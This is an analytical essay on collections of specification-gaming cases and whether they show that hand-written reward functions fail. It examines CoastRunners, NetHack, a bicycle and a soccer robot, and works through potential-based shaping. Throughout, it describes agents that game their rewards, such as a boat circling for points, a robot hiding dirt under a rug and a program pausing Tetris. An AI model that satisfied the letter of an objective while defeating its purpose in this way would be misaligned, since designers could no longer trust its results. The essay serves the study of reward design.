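# Specification gaming collections as evidence against hand-written reward functions

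## Hand-written rewards and the lists of their failures

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system satisfies the objective its designers stated without bringing about the outcome they intended. Researchers have seen it since at least the early 1980s, and for decades they passed the cases on by word of mouth, as jokes and warnings. From about 2015, several researchers began to collect the cases in lists. People enjoyed the lists, shared them widely, and soon cited them to argue that machines should learn objectives from human judgement, because experts so often fail to write down what they want.

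Many of the cases come from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that works by trial and error. An *agent* is a program that acts in a real or simulated environment. At each step it takes an action, and a rule called the *reward function* turns what happened into a number, the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a home robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets a positive reward for moving the mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. Over many attempts it learns what to do in each situation, and this learned behavior is called its *policy*.

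Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It pushes up the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G(t) = r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

Here r(t+1) is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. Suppose the programmer gives the robot a reward of 1 every time the mug lands in the sink, and sets γ at 0.9. Counting from the first landing, a robot that leaves the mug there gets a return of 1. A robot that keeps lifting the mug out and dropping it back in every four steps gets 1 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁸ + …, or about 2.9. Because this return is nearly three times as high, a good learning algorithm will tend to find the second behavior. The error is in the reward formula rather than the learning, since the programmer wanted the mug to stay in the sink but rewarded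 each landing.

That reward is a *hand-written reward*, meaning that a person wrote it as an explicit formula or program for this task. Researchers often use an *adopted score* instead, one that already existed for some other purpose, such as the points in a video game. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, explains that old Atari games are attractive because the goal of every game is to maximise the score, so nobody has to define a reward, and every laboratory works with the same one. A *learned reward*, or reward model, is a function that a program fits to data, usually human judgements about which behaviour is better. For the robot, researchers could show people pairs of short videos of it handling the mug, ask which they prefer, and fit a function that predicts their answers.

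Whatever its source, the reward used to train an agent is usually a *proxy* for the *true objective*, which is what the designers want. The dungeon game NetHack shows why designers use proxies. A player wins by "Ascension", which means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning with it to the surface. A program can easily detect this, so a faithful reward is easy to write, giving 1 for Ascension and 0 for everything else. But that is a *sparse reward*, which the agent gets only when it completes the whole task, and an agent that never completes it has nothing to learn from. One remedy is a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for partial progress. In NetHack, researchers commonly use the game's own score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. Dharna and colleagues report that many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition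 stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

Everyone in that competition could easily say what winning meant, but they had trouble turning it into a signal an agent could learn from. Irpan thinks that making a reward function is generally not that hard, but making one that encourages the right behaviour and is still learnable is. People who argue from the lists tend to confuse the difficulty of saying what they want with the difficulty of turning it into a learnable reward.

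### Gaming, bad learning and bugs

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This standard definition comes from *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). In reinforcement learning, people also call it reward hacking. It is easy to confuse with incompetence at the task.

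Irpan describes a simulated two-legged robot, the HalfCheetah, whose reward is its forward speed. In one training run it learned to move along on its back. Irpan guesses that random flailing first taught it that falling forward earned more than standing still. It would then have found that one big push produced a backflip and slightly more reward. Once it was flipping reliably, wriggling forward from where it landed was easier to learn than getting up and running. Running upright would have earned more reward, but the robot got stuck before learning to do it. The result therefore isn't reward hacking as Irpan uses the term, which is an unexpected solution that earns more than the intended one. Irpan calls reward hacking "the exception" and says that getting stuck like this is much more common.

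A rough way to tell whether the specification or the learning is at fault is to compare the reward the agent collected with the reward the intended behaviour would have earned. If the agent collected more, the specification is at fault. If it collected less, the learning is probably at fault, although an agent can also game the reward for one part of a task and still earn less than it would by finishing the whole task.

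Good surprises also need to be separated from gaming. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised its makers with Move 37 against Lee Sedol, and people were delighted. Krakovna and colleagues place such moves on the same spectrum as gaming and admit they have no objective way to tell the two apart, so the distinction has to depend on what the designer wanted.

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the fix is to change what earns reward. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent skip the challenge, and the fix is to change the environment. The second kind includes *simulator exploits*, in which an agent gets a high score from an error in the simulated world. For instance, one simulated robot that was supposed to walk instead hooked its legs together and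 slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues count such cases as specification gaming because they take "task specification" to cover the training environment as well as the reward. That choice is defensible, but it means that many entries on the lists are weak evidence about whether anyone wrote a bad reward function.

A related failure, goal misgeneralisation, falls outside even the broad definition because the reward is correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for cases where an agent's skills carry over to new situations but the goal it learned in training does not carry over as its designers wished.

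### Who made the lists

The earliest of the lists, Stuart Armstrong's *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, is dated 16 July 2015 on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong. Armstrong (2015) offered a handful of past cases to get readers thinking about how AI might misbehave, and the post now has six. One program paused a game of Tetris to avoid losing. An agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle went round in tiny circles, and a soccer robot stood by the ball and "vibrated" against it. In Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that invented its own rules of thumb, one of these rules found the system's most valuable discoveries and listed itself as their creator. The last two cases date from 2016 and 2017, so Armstrong must have added them later. In the space game Elite Dangerous, computer-controlled ships appeared with extremely powerful weapons, and a program that guessed people's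 gender from photographs of their irises may have relied on mascara.

Armstrong's readers checked his examples. One commenter traced the Elite Dangerous story to a programmer's own account and found an ordinary networking bug that had merged the properties of different weapons. Nothing in the reports suggested that the game's AI had learned to exploit the bug. The same commenter classed the mascara case as dataset bias, meaning that the training data happened to contain a misleading clue. The other four examples held up, and both doubtful ones are still in the post.

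The writer Gwern Branwen came to the subject through a story about a neural network that the army supposedly trained to spot tanks in photographs. The network is said to have learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the photographers had taken the pictures with and without tanks in different weather. For *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen searched for a primary source for more than half a decade without finding one, collected contradictory versions going back to 1992, and concluded that the event had probably never happened. Branwen urged people to replace the story with real cases and listed some at the end of the page.

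The list concentrates on wrong objectives because Branwen thinks them more dangerous than bad data. Most errors in a learning system make it slower or worse at the right task, but with a wrong reward function, "the better the algorithm is, the more useless (or dangerous) it becomes". The list includes conference papers, a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no rear bumpers, comments on a programmers' forum, and a case of dolphins that learned to manufacture rubbish when rewarded for finding it in their tank. Branwen was still adding cases in 2020. Catherine Olsson, another early collector, had gathered examples by the spring of 2018.

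Irpan's essay of February 2018 lists failures only in passing. He works on reinforcement learning in robotics, and he wanted newcomers to know how often the method fails, for all sorts of reasons. Some of his examples come from papers. In one, researchers at Salesforce trained a program to summarise news articles. Their reward was an adopted score, ROUGE, which automatically rates a summary by the phrases it shares with a reference summary. The program reached the highest ROUGE score of the models they compared, but its summaries broke up into fragments such as "In. . . And.", and the researchers used a different model in the end.

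Irpan also repeats three stories from colleagues. An agent learning to cross a room walked out of bounds instead, because ending the episode carried no penalty and staying in the room mostly brought negative rewards. A simulated arm was supposed to reach a point above a table. It hit the table so hard that the table fell over, and because the target's position depended on the table's, the target landed next to the arm. A simulated hand was rewarded for driving in a nail and punched the nail with its own limbs. When the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan says he heard these stories secondhand and has seen no videos, though he finds none of them implausible. Branwen copied all three stories along with this caveat.

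*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, March 2018) used a more formal procedure to collect stories from people who work with evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms copy candidate designs with random changes and let the best ones reproduce, often according to a *fitness function*, a score that plays much the same part as a reward. The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received more than 90 submissions and chose 27. Contributors gave first-hand accounts and became co-authors, some fifty in all, and they describe the paper as "fact-checked". The people who vouched for the stories were therefore largely those who had run the experiments, which is much better than hearsay but not the same as an outsider repeating the work.

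Lehman and colleagues mainly wanted to persuade biologists and others that evolution in a computer is as inventive as evolution in nature. Safety was at most a secondary concern. One of their four categories covers fitness functions that selected for the wrong thing, and another covers bugs that evolution exposed. The other two cover good results, namely solutions that were better than the experimenters had hoped for and solutions that resemble ones found in nature.

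Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, then gathered the scattered cases into a master list. *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) announced the list in April 2018 and credited the earlier collectors. The list is a spreadsheet with a short description of each case, its original source and the name of whoever supplied it. Anyone could propose an addition through an online form, anonymously and without having witnessed the experiment. Krakovna checked whether each case fitted the definition, which she meant to cover clear hacks and exclude merely poor solutions. In a later review, probably from the winter of 2019–20, she said the work had taken about ten hours in total and gave most of the credit to the people who had found and summarised the examples.

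The list began with 30 entries, and by the time of that review people had submitted 20 more through the form. Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 in April 2020. The list hardly grew after that, and a copy from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62. A reference page, Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, nevertheless refers to "hundreds of examples".

The credits in the 2024 copy show how much the collections borrowed from one another. Fourteen of the 62 entries come from Lehman and colleagues, and ten credit Branwen. Irpan, Armstrong and Olsson have two each, some of them shared, and four came from anonymous users of the form. Both of Irpan's entries rest on published papers, and the list leaves out his three second-hand stories. It still includes the Elite Dangerous superweapons under Armstrong's name, years after his commenter had explained them away.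 Armstrong had long since left the collecting to Krakovna. *The many ways AIs behave badly*, his follow-up post about the paper by Lehman and colleagues, refers readers to her list.

*AI Finds A Way* appeared in August 2026 as a sequel to the evolution paper, with Lehman, Clune and Krakovna among its authors. It covers machine learning in general and contains 26 anecdotes, 16 newly documented and ten from the public record. The authors sent their call through their networks and social media and approached some researchers directly. People could submit second-hand stories, but the authors asked them to say who might give a first-hand account. The paper acknowledges contributors by name instead of making them co-authors, because co-authorship had caused trouble before. In the call, the authors also promised contributors a chance to read the paper before publication. A supplement gives the source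 of every anecdote. The authors mostly left out staged tests, in which researchers set a trap to see whether a model will misbehave, and kept to surprises that turned up during other work. Like its predecessor, the paper mixes failures with triumphs. It files twelve of the 26 anecdotes under reward hacking, but also includes Move 37 and several scientific discoveries.

Most of these collectors hoped to replace speculation with real examples. Irpan was tired of hearing about imaginary superintelligences that turn the world into paperclips, when "present-day examples happen all the time". The examples also came to support the argument that designers should let an agent learn its reward from human judgement. According to this argument, even experts cannot foresee all the ways in which a capable agent will meet a written objective and miss its point, and closing loopholes one at a time will not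 keep up, but people can often recognise a good outcome more easily than they can define one.

The parts of this view were in print before the lists became well known. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named reward hacking among the accidents that follow from a wrong objective function. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a research programme for learning the reward function instead, arguing that users have only an implicit understanding of what they want. Krakovna and colleagues recommended learning from human feedback in the same post that announced the 60 examples, but warned that agents can game a learned reward as well. Five entries in the 2024 spreadsheet carry Jan Leike's name, and in each of them an agent found a flaw in a learned reward.

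## The racing boat that circled for points

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most players think the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives no points directly for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of the AI laboratory OpenAI, describes what happened when their team trained a reinforcement learning agent on that score.

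The team had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of its learning systems' performance on racing games, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. This was a natural assumption because a player normally has to follow the route to hit the targets along it. But the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent more than human players.

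Circling earned more than racing, so the fault lay in the objective. The learning had worked, unlike in the case of the HalfCheetah that got stuck on its back. The comparison between circling and completing the course matters more than the 20 percent figure, which is a poor measure of the agent's skill because people who believed they were in a race had little reason to look for the lagoon. Clark and Amodei also gave no raw scores, and they did not name the learning algorithm or say how many times the team had trained the agent, how many people played, or what instructions the players received.

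An invented example shows why circling wins and how far a simple repair would go. Suppose the targets along the whole course are worth 1,000 points, the loop in the lagoon earns 10 points a second, and the agent plays for 120 seconds, which is long enough to finish. The loop then earns 1,200 points and the race 1,000. If the programmer adds a bonus for crossing the finishing line, racing becomes the better choice once the bonus exceeds 200. Now let the agent play for 150 seconds. The loop earns 1,500, the race still earns 1,000, and the bonus has to exceed 500. For a game of T seconds, finishing pays better only if

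bonus > 10T − 1,000

A bonus of 300 would therefore work in the shorter game and fail in the longer one, although nobody had touched the reward.

Discounting means the bonus has to be larger, because it comes last. Suppose the agent makes one decision a second in the 120-second game, γ is 0.99, and the 1,000 points for racing arrive evenly over the two minutes. At the start, the discounted value of the loop is about 701 points and that of the race is about 584. The bonus has to make up the difference of 117, but a reward two minutes away is discounted to about 30 percent of its original value, so the bonus has to be nearly 390 points instead of 200.

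Some other repairs do not depend on the length of the game. The programmer could award points for each target only once, or reward only finishing, though that reward would be sparse. Clark and Amodei do not report trying any such repair. Their case shows that one objective failed the first time anyone trained an agent on it, but it does not show whether a second, more careful attempt would also have failed.

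### A score made for people

Nobody had written the CoastRunners score to train an agent. OpenAI ran the game through Universe, a platform it had released about two weeks before the post. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes how the platform let an agent use a computer as a person does, by looking at the pixels on the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The first release included 1,000 Flash games (small browser games), and 100 of these came with reward functions.

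With the older Atari games, OpenAI could read signs of success directly from the game's memory. Flash games stored that information in too many different ways for this to work, but many of them showed a score on the screen, so OpenAI built a neural network that read the number and passed it to the agent as its reward. When the company asked outside developers for more games, it described good candidates as having "an on-screen number (such as a game score)" or a well-defined objective. CoastRunners presumably got its reward from its on-screen score in the same way.

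A failure under an adopted score like this one is different evidence from a failure under a hand-written reward. Game designers write a racing game's scoring for people, who already know that the point is to win. They don't need to rule out circling in a lagoon, because hardly anyone would want to do that for long. A researcher who adopts the score may not know exactly how the game calculates it and may be unable to change it. If training goes wrong, the researcher has picked a bad measure, which is a different mistake from trying to write down an objective and leaving something out. The news summaries that deteriorated under ROUGE are another example.

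The boat example is still worth including on the lists because designers often adopt convenient measures, and it shows that a measure can suit human players but fail badly as a training target. But someone who argues that experts cannot write a safe reward needs cases in which experts tried to write one.

Whether the boat's behavior counts as a failure also depends on what the team wanted from the game. Krakovna and colleagues point out that researchers who use games to develop learning algorithms want to know whether an agent can achieve the objective it is given. For that purpose, they consider a loophole a good sign, since the agent has found a new way to get reward. The boat did very well by that standard, but it failed at racing, which the team thought its benchmark measured.

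### How the story changed

In OpenAI's account, the agent had no reward for finishing the race, and the points came with the game. Krakovna and colleagues, in a 2020 post, use the boat as their example of badly designed reward shaping and write that the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting green blocks along the track. This wording suggests that someone started with a reward for finishing and added points for the blocks to make the task easier to learn.

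The comparison is partly right, since the targets probably do help keep human players on the course. But a researcher who has added a shaping reward can rewrite it, or remove it and still have the original reward. If OpenAI had removed the target points from the CoastRunners score, the agent might have had no reward at all.

The 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues correctly identifies the source of the points, but it wrongly calls CoastRunners an Atari game and places it in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard set of Atari games for research. Universe included those Atari games, so the platform alone does not show whether CoastRunners was one of them. However, the text accompanying the picture in OpenAI's original post describes a "web game", and the Universe announcement mentions training agents on several Flash racing games. Broadview Press' *Case Study*, a teaching sheet for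 a textbook on AI and values, also calls CoastRunners an Atari game, in the same sentence that names Universe.

The console error does little harm to the argument, but it is odd in a paper that set out to verify the history of its anecdotes. Dharna and colleagues also changed OpenAI's words inside a quotation. Clark and Amodei wrote that they had assumed "the score the player earned" would reflect the goal of finishing, but the 2026 version replaces "the player" with "the agent". The original wording fits a team that was thinking about how the game works for people, which is probably why they made that mistaken assumption.

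Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different positions or the lagoon had not been there. Rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to get it to follow the path, as long as the items don't reappear. The same scoring rule could have seemed good on another course, so nobody can judge a reward function without looking at the environment where the agent will use it.

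### What OpenAI recommended

Clark and Amodei drew a general lesson from the boat. They wrote that designers often find it hard or even impossible to specify everything they want from an agent, so they use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure. "Often this works well", they wrote, but sometimes it leads to undesired or even dangerous actions.

OpenAI also had examples where rewarding a high game score led to sensible-looking play. *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games*, Clark's post for web game developers, describes an agent on another racing game, Neon Racer. The agent learned to gain points by hitting red cars and avoiding purple ones, and to use a speed boost. At first it scored about as well as a talented human player, and with more training it reached top scores.

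OpenAI mentioned careful reward design in half a sentence, then listed three lines of research that might reduce such failures. The first was learning from demonstrations, in which the agent copies how people do the task. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to complete the course, so an agent that imitated them would too. OpenAI could already record people playing through Universe, but it used the recordings to give agents a sensible start and then trained them on the reward. An agent that begins by racing and then trains on the CoastRunners score has the same incentive to move to the lagoon. Demonstrations would protect against this only if they replaced the score or continued to influence the agent throughout training.

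The second proposal was human feedback, in which people would judge the quality of the agent's attempts or share control with it while it played. Clark and Amodei thought it possible that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" would have kept the boat from going round in circles. That is plausible, since anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see that it was not racing, but OpenAI did not report an experiment on this game to test it. Experiments on learning a reward from human judgement followed in 2017.

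Under the third proposal, an agent would train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward function for a new one. The goal in most racing games is to finish, so the inferred reward might favour finishing however this game awarded points. Clark had expressed much the same hope to the game developers, whose games were supposed to supply the variety. Universe did not last long enough to show whether the idea would work. OpenAI later said it could not get good results from the platform, partly because programs often misread the state of a game from the screen.

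Clark and Amodei also gave two warnings about rewards obtained in these ways. First, an agent trained on many racing games in which leaving the road carries a small penalty might wrongly conclude that leaving the road matters little in a new setting where the stakes are much higher. Second, neural networks make strange errors on inputs known as adversarial examples. If a neural network supplies the reward, such errors could create "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal in the real world. An agent that found one of these regions would exploit it, just as the boat exploited the lagoon. OpenAI's own account of the boat therefore already contained a reason to doubt that learning the reward would end the problem.

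### Other adopted scores

OpenAI saw the same behaviour on a larger platform it released in 2018, which had more than 1,000 games, mostly from old consoles. *Gym Retro* (2018) reports "numerous examples" of agents that farmed the score instead of completing the game's implicit mission. In Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, characters got trapped in endless loops because looping earned points quickly. These examples show that the boat was not an isolated case, but they can't be used to estimate a rate because OpenAI did not say how many games it had tried or in how many of them this happened.

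In the same announcement, OpenAI said that training on score works well in games like Gradius, a shooting game in which players get points for each enemy they hit and survive by dodging. OpenAI's explanation was that the rewards come often and the difficulty is mostly in reacting quickly. Shooting enemies and staying alive are also most of what a human player is trying to do, so an agent trained on score is less likely to play in a way the designers didn't intend.

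NetHack, a dungeon game won by bringing back an amulet, is a more instructive comparison because the researchers who adopted its score knew the risk. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned the game into a research platform in *The NetHack Learning Environment*. They thought machine learning would be unable to win the game for the foreseeable future, and recommended comparing agents by score in the meantime. But they warned that experts can win while keeping their score as low as possible, and that training agents to maximise it was probably not enough to solve the game. They still considered the score "a sensible proxy for incremental progress".

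The following year's competition cast doubt on that judgement. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports 631 submissions from 483 registered entrants, who could train an agent or program a bot by hand. The organisers ranked the entries by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. No entry came close to winning the game, so the median decided the order. The best entry had a median of 5,300 points. A winning game yields at least 12,200, and human players who win average 6.98 million.

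The median, the middle score when an entry's games are ranked, shaped how teams played. The organisers made each entry play a rotating set of characters, some much weaker than others. An entry could raise its median by keeping a weak character alive a little longer, but not by playing one brilliant game with a strong character. Hambro and colleagues noticed that some entries deliberately stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, away from dangerous monsters. Many of their characters then probably starved, because food runs out quickly for a player who doesn't explore. Other entries quit a game once it had passed a certain score, to avoid using up the time allowed for the evaluation. Two entries that showed signs of this quit 44 and 46 percent of their games.

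Dharna and colleagues describe this as a result of training, saying that high-scoring agents "learned to 'camp'" on the early levels and kill monsters. The competition report supports only part of that. Hand-programmed bots took the top three places overall. The best entry in the neural category, from a team called RAPH, was a hybrid. Its neural network had learned how to fight, which earned most of the points, but rules written by the team decided when to fight and how to explore. The organisers singled out this entry and one other for apparently staying on the first level. Since RAPH's exploration code was hand-written, that restriction almost certainly came from the programmers. Other agents may have learned to stay put by themselves, but Hambro and colleagues blame the teams, many of which "indulged in strategies that optimised in-game score" at the expense of going deeper.

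The competitors knew what winning NetHack meant. They pursued the score because the ranking rewarded it, not because anyone had failed to put the goal into words. The organisers suggested a better hand-written measure, perhaps one that gave credit for a series of recognised achievements on the way to winning. They did not propose learning a measure from human judgement.

Researchers still use the score for training but check progress in another way. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to play NetHack, which no AI system had yet solved, and used the change in game score as the reward. Because the score does not always go with winning, they also reported how deep the agents went and a separate estimate of progress based on records of human games. Some agents could call on ready-made skills, such as exploring a level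 or fighting a monster, while others had to choose every basic action themselves. For agents this far from winning, training on the score still led deeper into the dungeon, and those with skills gained 7.2 times as much depth as those without over the same amount of training.

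## The bicycle and the soccer robot: rewards for partial progress

In two older cases on the lists, unlike in CoastRunners and NetHack, people wrote their own reward for a particular task and included a shaping reward for partial progress.

The first is a simulated bicycle. Jette Randløv was a doctoral student in Preben Alstrøm's reinforcement learning group at the Niels Bohr Institute. The group began with the problem of staying upright. Randløv (1998) describes the set-up in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step, the agent received the tilt of the bicycle, how that tilt was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. It could twist the handlebars or lean to one side. The only feedback was a punishment for falling over.

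This worked, but slowly. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. Randløv trained each of 40 agents until it could balance for 1,000 seconds, which took about 500 falls on average. Randløv thought such limited feedback had a great advantage over training on correct answers, because the trainer doesn't need to know how to ride and only has to say which states of the system are good and which to avoid.

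A punishment for falling gives the agent no reason to ride towards a goal. A reward for reaching the goal would be sparse, because a beginner steering at random will hardly ever get there. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance and then ride to a goal. They rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but at first did not penalise it for moving away, and the agent learned to ride in circles.

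On each lap, the agent received a reward while the bicycle approached the goal and no penalty while it moved away. A steady turn is also stable, so circling helped the agent avoid falls.

Branwen's summary in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes the bicycle as circling "around the goal", and *Specification Gaming Examples*, the 2024 copy of Krakovna's list, repeats that sentence word for word. This can't be exactly right, because a bicycle that circles with the goal at the centre never gets closer to it and would earn nothing for progress. The circles must have been off-centre or somewhere else.

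Both lists also omit the fix. Randløv and Alstrøm made the reward depend on the bicycle's heading, with a penalty for pointing away from the goal, and the bicycle then reached it. According to Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues (2026), in *Path following and stabilization of a bicycle model*, the 1998 agent kept its balance and steered to a target 1,000 metres away. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, complains that an earlier reinforcement learning rider, evidently this one, needed 1,700 practice rides and still couldn't go in a straight line. But the researchers had noticed the circling and got the behaviour they wanted by revising the reward by hand.

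The evidence for the soccer robot is weaker than for the bicycle because it is second-hand. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports that David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded their robot for touching the ball. The reward was sensible, since a player who never touches the ball is unlikely to score, but the robot learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as it could. Krakovna's list credits the case to Ng and colleagues and leaves out Andre and Teller, which makes the report look first-hand. The behaviour is still plausible because it has the same cause as the bicycle's. The robot gained reward each time it made contact and lost nothing when it broke contact, so it could collect the reward repeatedly without making further progress.

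### Making the agent pay the reward back

A corridor with three places, A, B and the goal, shows the problem and its solution. The agent starts at A and moves one place per step. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 3 and ends the episode. To help the agent learn, the programmer adds 1 for every move towards the goal and nothing for a move back.

With the discount factor γ at 0.9, an agent that shuttles between A and B forever gets

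1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

An agent that goes straight to the goal gets 1 for the first move and 1 + 3 for the second, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, which is less than it would get by shuttling. The programmer could make finishing the better choice by raising the reward for the goal above about 3.74. But with γ at 0.99, which gives later rewards more weight, that reward would have to be almost 49. As with a finishing bonus in CoastRunners, the right figure depends on settings that have nothing to do with what the programmer wants.

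A flat penalty of 1 for each retreat, like a penalty for riding away from the goal, works far better. But each lap still earns a net reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because the penalty comes one step after the reward and is discounted. Shuttling forever returns about 0.53, which is less than the agent gets by reaching the goal here, but an agent that could not reach the goal would still prefer shuttling to standing still.

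Ng and colleagues found a form of shaping that removes even this leftover. The programmer first gives every state a number, its *potential*, written Φ. States that seem closer to success usually get a higher potential. When the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a better state therefore adds reward, moving back subtracts it, and the γ corrects for the delay between them. In the corridor, let Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 2 and Φ(goal) = 0. The move from A to B now earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and the move back earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. After discounting, a lap returns 0.8 − 0.99 = −0.19, and an endless series of laps returns −1. The direct route returns 0.8 for the first move and 0.9 × (3 − 2) = 0.9 for the second, a total of 1.7.

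| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With +1 for each approach | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttling between A and B | 0 | 5.26 | −1 |
| A, B, goal | 2.7 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

Potential-based shaping has lowered both of the original returns by 1, which is the potential of A, where the agent started. The same thing happens in any environment. Take any path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the shaping rewards with their discounts:

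[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these two cancel. The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which cancels against the third, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the path goes on forever, the first of these terms shrinks to nothing, provided γ is less than 1 and the potentials stay within some limit. If the path ends, the programmer makes the term vanish by giving every final state a potential of 0. In both cases

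shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), because it depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from the total reward of every course of action, so the best one stays the best. This is also true when outcomes are random, because the equation holds on every possible path and therefore on average. The sum can start from any state along the way, so the best action in every state stays the same.

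The goal has a potential of 0 in the example because of the condition on final states. Suppose A also had a side exit that ended the episode with no reward of its own, and the programmer carelessly gave that exit a potential of 5. Leaving by it would return 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, more than the 1.7 for reaching the goal. The agent would keep the reward it got from the exit's potential, because the episode would end before a later step could subtract it.

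Applied to soccer, the formula would remove the robot's incentive to vibrate against the ball. The potential could be 1 in every state where the robot touches the ball and 0 in every other state. With γ at 0.9, making contact adds 0.9 to the reward and breaking it subtracts 1, so the robot loses a little each time it vibrates. It would still have an immediate reason to go to the ball, but it would lose that reward when it left, so in the end only the reward for playing soccer well would count.

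Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the programmer knows something more about the environment, potential-based shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. They traced some "well-known 'bugs'" in reward shaping to extra rewards that were not potential-based.

Despite the converse, many other shaping rewards will be harmless in a particular environment. Randløv and Alstrøm got their bicycle to the goal without the theorem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. But a programmer has to know how the environment behaves to choose among those changes, and in the listed cases the environment was usually what surprised people.

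### What the programmer still has to get right

The ideal potential for a state is the best return the agent can get from there. In the corridor this is 2.7 at A and 3 at B. Both correct moves then earn exactly 0 and the move from B back to A earns −0.57, so the agent gets immediate feedback on a mistake instead of having to learn from a distant reward. Training would be unnecessary if these values were known in advance, so Ng and colleagues suggested building potentials from rough guesses, such as the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals completed. A bad guess may slow learning or send the agent exploring in the wrong direction, but it does not make the wrong behaviour optimal.

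It is less clear how much this helps in practice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the method with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot, a much bigger problem than a corridor. Potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, but they were significantly more robust to changes in the size of the shaping terms. This robustness is roughly what one would hope for from the theorem, since multiplying a potential by ten gives another potential and leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas multiplying an ordinary bonus by ten may make a different behaviour best. But the theorem concerns the best policy, which a learning algorithm may never find, so the HalfCheetah that wriggled along on its back could still have got stuck.

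A more serious limit is that the theorem preserves whatever objective the programmer started with, even a bad one. Krakovna's list includes a line-following robot that could turn left, turn right or go forward. Its trainer rewarded it for staying on the track. The robot learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the path round a curve. No potential function can fix this, because staying on the track was the whole objective and reversing satisfied it. The CoastRunners score has the same problem.

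*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) shows this limit in an experiment that was not meant to test the theorem. A simulated cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so a covered cell earns the same reward as a clean one. The true objective counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

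Random exploration rarely found the few cells that mattered, so Osei added potential-based shaping. The potential rose as the robot got closer to the nearest dirt or, when it was carrying some, to the bin. After 500 training episodes, the robot scored 23 on the sensor's measure and 0 on the true one. It had covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. The shaping introduced no new loophole, but it could not close the one already in the sensor.

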